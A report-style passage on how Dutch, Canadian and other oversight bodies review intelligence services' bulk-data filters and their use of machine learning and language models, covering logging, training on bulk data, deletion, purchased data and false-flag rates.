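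According to the CTIVD, the framework substantially reduces the amount of data, although the public report gives no percentage. The services sometimes deliberately make it broad to discover unknown threats, especially cyberattacks. They have a reasonable argument for this, because a filter that recognises only known suspects can't find anybody new. However, they then store more data that turns out to be irrelevant.

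The services also discard some traffic, largely at random, because they lack the capacity to store or transmit it. This protects privacy for now, but the CTIVD points out that the protection may disappear when the services get more capacity. Germany's Constitutional Court had refused to rely on technical limits for much the same reason.

### Checks that missed the actual problem

In most cases the services had permission to store only metadata from communications that passed the framework. But their staff did not use the terms "metadata" and "content" consistently. A message's subject line could count as content in law while the technical systems treated it as metadata. The difference matters because a subject line such as "Your biopsy results" can reveal sensitive information. The CTIVD could not tell whether the services stored only metadata, and called the inconsistent use of terms careless.

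The services' technical staff had a useful summary of each permission, and a second employee was supposed to check each filter. But this check sometimes covered only the code. Suppose the minister allows the services to keep traffic from devices linked to an investigation into a country, and a programmer writes a filter that keeps all traffic from that country. A colleague could confirm that the code does what the programmer intended without either of them noticing that the filter is much broader than the permission.

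Filters can also become wrong without any change to the code. For some time the services had no standard check for changes in the kind of data a stream contained. In one incident they stored more data than they had permission for, and after investigating they concluded that the filter had not been specific enough. They now test filters before using them on a new stream, but the CTIVD found that these tests still did not cover streams whose contents change during interception. For example, a filter might keep all traffic to certain servers because a group under investigation uses them. If a shopping app later moves to the same servers, the filter will start to store its customers' data.

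### How the Dutch ministers replied

The interior and defence ministers accepted all the recommendations on 27 August 2026. In *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 85 over de toepassing van het filterkader* (2026), they promised a new policy on definitions by the end of the year and said the services were already following it where possible. The second check on each filter will also have to cover whether the filter fits the permission. The services will create a procedure for checking filters as data streams change, but the ministers gave no date.

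The ministers stressed that the CTIVD had found nothing unlawful. The AIVD's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie op CTIVD-rapport nr. 85 over de toepassing van het filterkader* (2026), an internal memo to the interior minister, went further and said the report clearly showed that the services had implemented the Temporary Act in a controlled and adequate way. That conclusion is too generous, because the CTIVD reviewed only one of the three kinds of filter and reported an incident in which the services stored data without permission, though it did not formally rule on whether this was unlawful.

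The ministers also welcomed the repeal of an earlier filter on download and streaming traffic. They argue that the Temporary Act has made the services more effective and kept the safeguards in place. But with fewer exclusions at the start, the remaining filters matter more. The CTIVD plans to examine leads and selectors next, and also expects to review the separation between designated staff and investigators.

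## Applying existing checks to machine learning and language models

A reviewer who checks an ordinary search or filter can read what a person typed or programmed. A machine-learning model is harder to check because developers fit it to example data, and its behaviour then depends on thousands or billions of numbers that nobody can read like a rule. A language model is a machine-learning model fitted to huge amounts of text so that it can answer questions, translate and summarise.

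### What the services use and what outsiders infer

CSIS planned to start a pilot in early 2026 with AI tools that transcribe audio, translate material and help analysts examine documents, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). It also planned to test a chatbot that helps staff write, edit and summarise documents. A spokesman said people always review the output and that CSIS assesses the impact of AI tools it is considering. These tasks do not necessarily involve bulk datasets, since a transcription tool may process only one intercepted call. Communications Security Establishment Canada, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, has long developed its own machine-learning tools. It uses machine learning to detect attacks on government networks and to classify malicious software.

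The Dutch evidence is less specific. The CTIVD mentions improving models as one possible use of bulk data, and the services analyse patterns in such data, but neither fact shows that they use machine learning in that analysis. Germany's 2026 reform provides for AI-supported data analysis, but this does not show whether the services already use it.

The campaign group Privacy International tried to fill similar gaps for the United Kingdom. In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), it concluded that the British services probably use AI to summarise and translate material, profile people and analyse sentiment. It relied on limited public information and on assumptions based on other countries and what AI tools can do. Some of this is well supported. As the group notes, the then heads of the CIA and MI6 described in 2024 using AI to summarise material and find important information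 in large amounts of data. The group's view that AI probably helps to identify intelligence targets is plausible but rests more on inference.

### The Dutch finding on "support"

In June 2026, the CTIVD made the most direct finding so far on models and bulk data. It found that some departments of the AIVD and MIVD had unlawfully exempted bulk datasets from the usual rules when they used them for supporting work rather than directly for intelligence.

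The CTIVD introduces the subject with examples of support, such as improving models or applications and helping the services use their other powers. It does not specify which of these purposes the unlawful cases served. It also does not mention training AI in its finding, and a "model" could be a formula that somebody wrote by hand. The report therefore does not establish that either service unlawfully trained an AI model on bulk data.

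However, the CTIVD's reasoning would apply to training, since the rules make no exception for supporting work. The CTIVD says such work also intrudes on privacy. If the AIVD trained a model on the invented list of two million airline passengers, it would have to classify the list, remove unnecessary data and observe the time limits, just as it would for a search.

The Dutch government replied that the datasets contained mostly technical data and very little personal data. The services had long had a policy for data they use to enrich other data, run tests, do technical or cryptological research, or exercise their powers. Under this policy, they may exempt a dataset only if the intrusion is small, and may not give exempted datasets in bulk to intelligence teams. The list of purposes does not include training models, though a service could perhaps describe it as technical research. The ministers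 accepted that the policy had no legal basis and promised to address this in the new intelligence law.

There is a reasonable case for treating training differently from searching. An independent review of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, quoted in Interface's *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), argued that services building a model use the structure of a whole dataset and do not look for individual records. For example, a model can learn what an ordinary flight looks like without anybody reading about a particular passenger.

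Marion Oswald, who co-wrote a study of British public attitudes, takes a stricter view. According to Computer Weekly, she argues that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if software does the analysis and nobody sees the data. Only one in ten people in the study supported the use of predictive tools by national security agencies. The two positions are partly compatible, because training may intrude less than a search and still need a legal basis. How the service uses the model also matters a great deal. If it uses the model to pick out unusual travellers, the training affects people whose data the service never looked at.

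### Is an answer from a model a query or an exploitation?

If CSIS connected a language model to the passenger list, an officer could both query and exploit the list by typing ordinary sentences.

| What the officer or developer does | What the software might do | Nearest Canadian term |
|---|---|---|
| Asks "Did Anna Berg fly to Istanbul in May?" | Looks up one name | Query |
| Asks "Who travels like these three suspects?" | Compares all two million passengers | Exploitation |
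| Asks "What should I know about Anna Berg?" | Looks her up, finds out who booked with her and infers that they are a couple | Both |
| Trains a model on the list | Adjusts the model's numbers using every row | Unclear |

A reviewer should classify an answer by what the software did rather than by how the question was worded, because a question about one person may lead the software to analyse many others. If the answer contains a conclusion that does not appear in any row of the dataset, such as a relationship between two passengers, it is probably the result of exploitation.

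The label also matters because CSIS does not have to record queries of publicly available datasets. It could therefore treat a chatbot's answers from a public directory as queries and keep no record of them, even if the chatbot had compared thousands of entries.

A chatbot could also remove a human check. If any investigator could query a model connected to a Canadian or foreign dataset, no designated analyst would first look at the reasons for the query. CSIS could avoid this by giving only designated employees access to the chatbot, though this would make it less convenient.

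Training a model is harder to classify. CSIS could argue that training produces no intelligence and so is not exploitation. But it would then have to explain which power allows it to train on approved datasets, since the Act allows designated employees to query and exploit them.

Dutch law raises a similar problem, because the services need approval to identify somebody from intercepted metadata but not from hacked or purchased records. A model connected to both kinds of data could answer an officer's question from intercepted call records when the officer expected it to use a purchased subscriber file. The software would have to exclude the intercepted records unless the investigation had permission to use them.

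### Deleting data after training

A service can let a language model search the passenger list to answer questions, or it can train the model on the list. If the model only searches, the service can remove the passengers from future answers by deleting the list, any index built from it and any saved answers the model can reach. But training changes the model's parameters, and deleting the list doesn't reverse those changes.

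The amount of personal data in a trained model varies. A small model that estimates how unusual a journey is may contain little more than averages. A language model can memorise parts of its training text and might reproduce a passport number from that text in response to certain prompts.

A reviewer can test whether the model has memorised individual rows if the service prepares before training. For example, the service could add 50 invented passengers to the list, each with a random passport number. If the trained model can complete those numbers, it has memorised those rows and probably some real passengers' rows too. If it cannot, that is reassuring but not conclusive, because a different question might still extract the numbers.

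The AIVD has to destroy a hacked dataset when its time limit expires, but it is not clear whether this duty also covers a model trained on the data. The AIVD could argue that a model contains no personal data if nobody can recover a passenger's details from it. This is a fair argument for a small statistical model, but the service should have to support it with tests. A similar question would arise in Canada when CSIS has to destroy a dataset whose authorisation has ended.

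The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the list, which is easy for a small model but can be very expensive for a large one. Other methods are meant to remove the influence of certain data from a trained model, but a reviewer would find it hard to confirm that they had removed all of it.

To retrain the right models, the service needs to know which datasets it used for each one. The kind of tracing that the Dutch services have agreed to study is usually impractical for a trained model, because one row changes a great many of the model's numbers very slightly. Keeping a list of the datasets used for each version of a model, with their end dates, is much easier. If the CTIVD then ordered the AIVD to destroy the passenger list, both would at least know which models to examine.

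### Logging searches that software makes

One question to a language model can lead to dozens of searches. If an officer asks whom Anna Berg might have met in Istanbul, the software may look her up in the passenger list, search a hotel register, retrieve her phone contacts and then repeat all this with other spellings of her name. A log of the officer's question would not show whose data the software opened, and a log of the searches might list them under the software's account without showing who asked or why.

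The service therefore needs to record both, and link them:

- the officer, the question and the permission that applied at the time
- the version of the model and its standing instructions
- every search, the dataset it used and the records it returned
- the answer and what the officer did with it.

The service should save the answer when the model gives it, because the same model may answer differently the next day, or the service may have replaced the model by the time a reviewer arrives. Asking the model to explain an old answer is not enough, because its explanation may not match what the software did. For translations and summaries, the reviewer also needs the original, since a summary could leave out the one sentence that cleared a suspect.

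The software must also check the officer's permissions before every search. If it has access to all datasets through its own account, an officer who is not allowed to open a strictly restricted dataset could still receive its contents in a summary. The Dutch services already have trouble withdrawing employees' permissions on time, and a chatbot that relied on the same outdated permissions would give employees faster access to data they should no longer see.

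These logs would be very large. If 500 officers each asked 20 questions a day and each question led to 40 searches, the service would record 400,000 searches a day. Reviewers would need software to analyse them, and some do not have it. When the think tank Interface surveyed oversight practitioners about purchased data, one delegation said it could obtain logs but had no tool to review them effectively. Another delegation works under a law that requires the services to provide such a tool. One service had supplied a version it considered sufficient, but the oversight body found it inadequate. The practitioner who reported this wanted oversight bodies to be involved earlier, while services are still developing the tools.

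### Datasets that a model combines

Language models also make it easier to combine datasets. The Dutch government's fear that the services would have to assess all their datasets at once applies less here, because a service must choose which datasets to connect to a model. If the AIVD connects six, it can assess those six together without assessing the rest.

The government's rules may already support this, since they provide for a joint assessment of datasets that in fact form one. The services' policy also forbids them to split a dataset to obtain a lighter access regime. If the AIVD merged six datasets into one file to train a model, it would be hard to argue that the file was still six datasets. The case is less clear if a model searches the six datasets separately, although the officer may learn just as much about Anna Berg.

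The ministers argue that combining data can also protect people, because it can help rule out a link between somebody and a foreign state and allows the services to use wiretaps more sparingly. A combined assessment could take this into account. For example, the AIVD could show how often the six datasets together cleared someone who had looked suspicious in one of them.

### Purchased data and outside suppliers

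A service that buys data or software may not know how the seller produced it. The law professor Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for secret activities that rely on opaque algorithms. Interface applies the term to purchased data that services analyse with AI.

Interface distinguishes between data that a service stores on its own servers and data that a company holds and lets the service access. The second arrangement is harder to oversee. The company may delete data late or keep the logs to itself, and the service might not be able to prevent this. The service's searches may also reveal its interests to the company.

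Interface sent oversight bodies a questionnaire and held a workshop in May 2025 to find out how they cope. Participants came from twelve bodies in eleven democracies, including NSIRA, the CTIVD, the BfDI and Germany's Independent Control Council. Ten delegations answered in writing.

| Subject | What the practitioners reported |
|---|---|
| New contracts with data sellers | All but one delegation said the services do not have to inform them |
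| Approval of purchases by an independent body | Required for at least some purchases in two countries |
| Data that the services send to companies for processing | Two delegations have a full overview and six do not |
| Removal of unnecessary data, including on companies' servers | Three delegations can trace it |
| The services' checks on the accuracy of purchased data | Six delegations can evaluate them |
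| Logs of how the services process the data | Nine delegations can access them |
| Transfers of purchased data to partners | No delegation had inspected or audited them |

These are anonymous self-assessments from a small group, and some answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Half the countries first reported that at least some purchases needed prior authorisation. Interface then realised that this could mean approval by a manager or a minister. When it asked specifically about authorisation by independent bodies, only two countries still reported such a requirement. The general picture is still fairly convincing, because practitioners have little reason to understate their own powers.

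Access to logs was also more limited than it first appeared. The only participant who answered a question about logs on companies' servers said that the services in that country would not grant access to them. In another country, the oversight body can require companies to help with its investigations. This power would be especially useful for AI products, because the supplier may be the only one who knows what data it used for training or when it changed the model.

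Some participants doubted whether reading contracts was worth the time, and one feared it would slow down the services. Others had found contracts useful for discovering what a service was doing. Contracts matter more than usual for AI products because they can require the supplier to announce new versions, keep logs, delete data and allow tests. A reviewer who sees the contract only after the service has signed it can do little about a missing clause. No delegation reported a binding power to stop or delay a contract.

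Reviewers can test a product whose inner workings they can't see. They could ask the service to run it on records of a few thousand invented people, for whom they already know the correct results, and to repeat the test after each update. This would reveal many errors, but it would not show whether the supplier had obtained its training data lawfully.

The legal basis for partnerships with companies can also be uncertain. In February 2025 the CTIVD told parliament that the Dutch services had no adequate legal basis for certain structured partnerships with companies on cybersecurity, and that some were therefore unlawful. The ministers disagreed, arguing that the existing Act was sufficient, but the services were working on policy rules for such partnerships. An AI supplier that regularly receives data from a service and returns results could raise the same problem.

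Bronskill (2026) reports in *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities* that NSIRA found shortcomings in how the Canadian military protects privacy when it collects public information online. NSIRA accepted that the military had the legal authority to collect this information, but pointed out that public information can still raise privacy concerns when the government collects and analyses it. The same concern applies to a model trained on millions of public profiles.

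### Ten million people and 100 targets

A hypothetical service uses a model to screen ten million people, of whom 100 are real targets. The model finds 99 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It produces 99 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so about one flag in a hundred is correct.

The service could truthfully describe this model as 99.9 per cent accurate. A reviewer needs to know how many people it flags and how many of them are real targets. These figures depend partly on the threshold, the score above which the model flags somebody. With a higher threshold, the service would miss more targets but flag far fewer innocent people. The last two rows below illustrate this with invented figures.

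| Threshold | Targets found | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Stricter | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Strictest | 60 | 100 | 38% |

None of these thresholds is right for every purpose. A service looking for people about to carry out an attack might accept 10,000 false flags if an officer only checks each name against another file. It would be much harder to justify tapping 10,000 phones. The reviewer should therefore ask who chose the threshold, and what happens to people after the model flags them.

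The average can also hide an unfair distribution. Suppose that one million of the ten million people often travel to a certain region, and that the model wrongly flags 5,000 of them (0.5 per cent) and 5,000 of the remaining nine million. The overall rate is still about 0.1 per cent, but frequent travellers to the region are nine times as likely as the others to be wrongly flagged.

Repeated screening does more harm than a single run. If the service ran the model every month and the errors fell on different people each time, it would wrongly flag about 119,000 people at least once in a year. If the errors always fell on the same people, the number would stay near 10,000, but those people would come under suspicion every month. A reviewer needs the flags from several months to tell which is happening.

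Services often answer such concerns by pointing out that a human checks the results. At ten minutes per flag, checking everyone flagged in the example would take one person about 42 working weeks. The reviewer should ask how many flags the officers reject. If only one flag in a hundred is correct and the officers approve half of all flags, the human check isn't working.

An inspector would find it harder to verify that the model finds 99 per cent of the targets. The inspector could check thousands of people the model did not flag without finding the one target it missed. The service could instead test the model on known past targets. But even if the model found 99 out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 95 per cent, and future targets may behave differently from those the service has already caught.

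A reviewer should therefore ask for:

- the number of people screened and flagged in each run
- the outcome for a random sample of flagged people, including how long officers spent on each
- error rates for different groups, and the data behind them
- the results at other thresholds, and the reasons for the one chosen
- a comparison with a simpler method, such as a search for known phone numbers
- a list of other files and partners that received the flags, so that the service can correct mistakes.

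Some services may not have all this information. In *Survey of Canadian Security Intelligence Service Technical Capabilities*, NSIRA found that CSIS lacked a consistent way to assess how effective and valuable its technical capabilities were. That finding covers more than AI, but a service that does not measure whether a tool works cannot show that the tool's false flags are proportionate.

### How the oversight bodies are examining AI

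The CTIVD's exploratory inquiry into AI and automated data analysis grew out of its continuing work on how the Dutch services manage their data and computer systems. As part of that work, the CTIVD meets the services' chief information officers every quarter. In the new inquiry, it will map the services' applications and their risks, but will not rule on whether the applications are lawful.

Canada's NSIRA told ministers in October 2025 that it was starting a *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025). The review will examine how departments define, use and govern AI, to give NSIRA a baseline for later reviews. NSIRA can demand documents, interviews and access to systems, and may inspect some technical systems itself. In December 2025 it listed the review as in progress.

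NSIRA has also introduced short reviews based on its own technical analysis. It announced the first in *Technical Assurance Review (TAR) of a Specific Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS)* (2025) and had made them a permanent programme by the time of *Technical Assurance Review (TAR) of a Specific CSE Activity* (2026). This format could suit AI well, because a service may replace a model before reviewers finish a multi-year study.

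New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence, Brendan Horsley, has reviewed how the country's two intelligence agencies assess, approve and use AI systems. His report is classified, but in the public summary, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (2026), he found that both agencies had been cautious. They used AI to speed up work such as sorting large amounts of data for human analysts, and neither relied on its output to make decisions. The summary contains no error rates and leaves out technical capabilities, so outsiders cannot judge how well the human checks work.

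Horsley's practical criticisms are useful for other countries. The agencies had scattered their guidance on AI tools across their document systems, and some documents did not explain the risks well enough. He wants an authoritative, up-to-date source of information on each tool. The agencies' expert group is supposed to create a central register of the AI systems in use. Horsley also wants the agencies to build support for oversight into the systems while they are still at an early stage. This would be much cheaper than adding logs later, as the Dutch services now have to do.

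### Does the law need to mention AI?

New Zealand's intelligence law does not expressly mention AI. According to Horsley, whether using AI is lawful depends on what the agency does with it. An agency can test a tool on made-up data without authorisation. If it uses AI in covert surveillance of a private place, it needs a warrant, but the warrant authorises the intrusion, not the AI.

This approach keeps the law from becoming outdated with each new technique and prevents a service from avoiding it by describing its software as statistics. The Dutch dispute over simple and complex analyses also showed how difficult it is to base approval on the technique. A phone number search affects the number's owner in much the same way whether an officer or a language model runs it.

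Privacy International disagrees, arguing that Britain's Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps for AI and that the intelligence services are exempt from many of the safeguards in other laws. It wants stronger safeguards and bans on some uses, especially in automated decision-making. The Dutch ban on fully automated decisions is a sensible minimum, but it does not stop a service from automatically screening ten million people and having an officer glance at the results.

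Interface also calls for new rules, though its proposals are more about purchased data than AI. It wants warrants for such data, a legal basis for using data on companies' servers, and a compulsory inventory that includes databases held by companies. It found that none of the four countries whose laws it compared, including Germany and the Netherlands, had coherent legislation covering purchased data from acquisition to deletion.

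Both sides can draw on the Dutch finding on support. The CTIVD did not need a law on AI to find the practice unlawful, because the existing rules covered every use of a bulk dataset. But those rules were written for data that officers search, and the CTIVD itself suggested a separate legal basis for supporting work. Existing rules can prohibit unregulated training, but they are less suited to deciding which training to allow.

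New approval powers would be most useful before a service trains a model on bulk data and before it uses a model to screen a large population, two points where present law gives outsiders little say. Searches for a single person could remain under the existing rules, even if a chatbot carries them out. In Germany, the Independent Control Council's judges could approve training and screening projects and its inspectors could test the models, although Schantz found no such role for the Council in the July draft of the reform.

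The services could reasonably worry about more paperwork, because suppliers can update their models every few weeks and a judge could not reconsider each version. An approval could instead set limits on the purpose, the datasets and the number of false flags. The service could then change the model within those limits, but would have to apply again if it added a dataset or if tests showed that the new version wrongly flagged more people.
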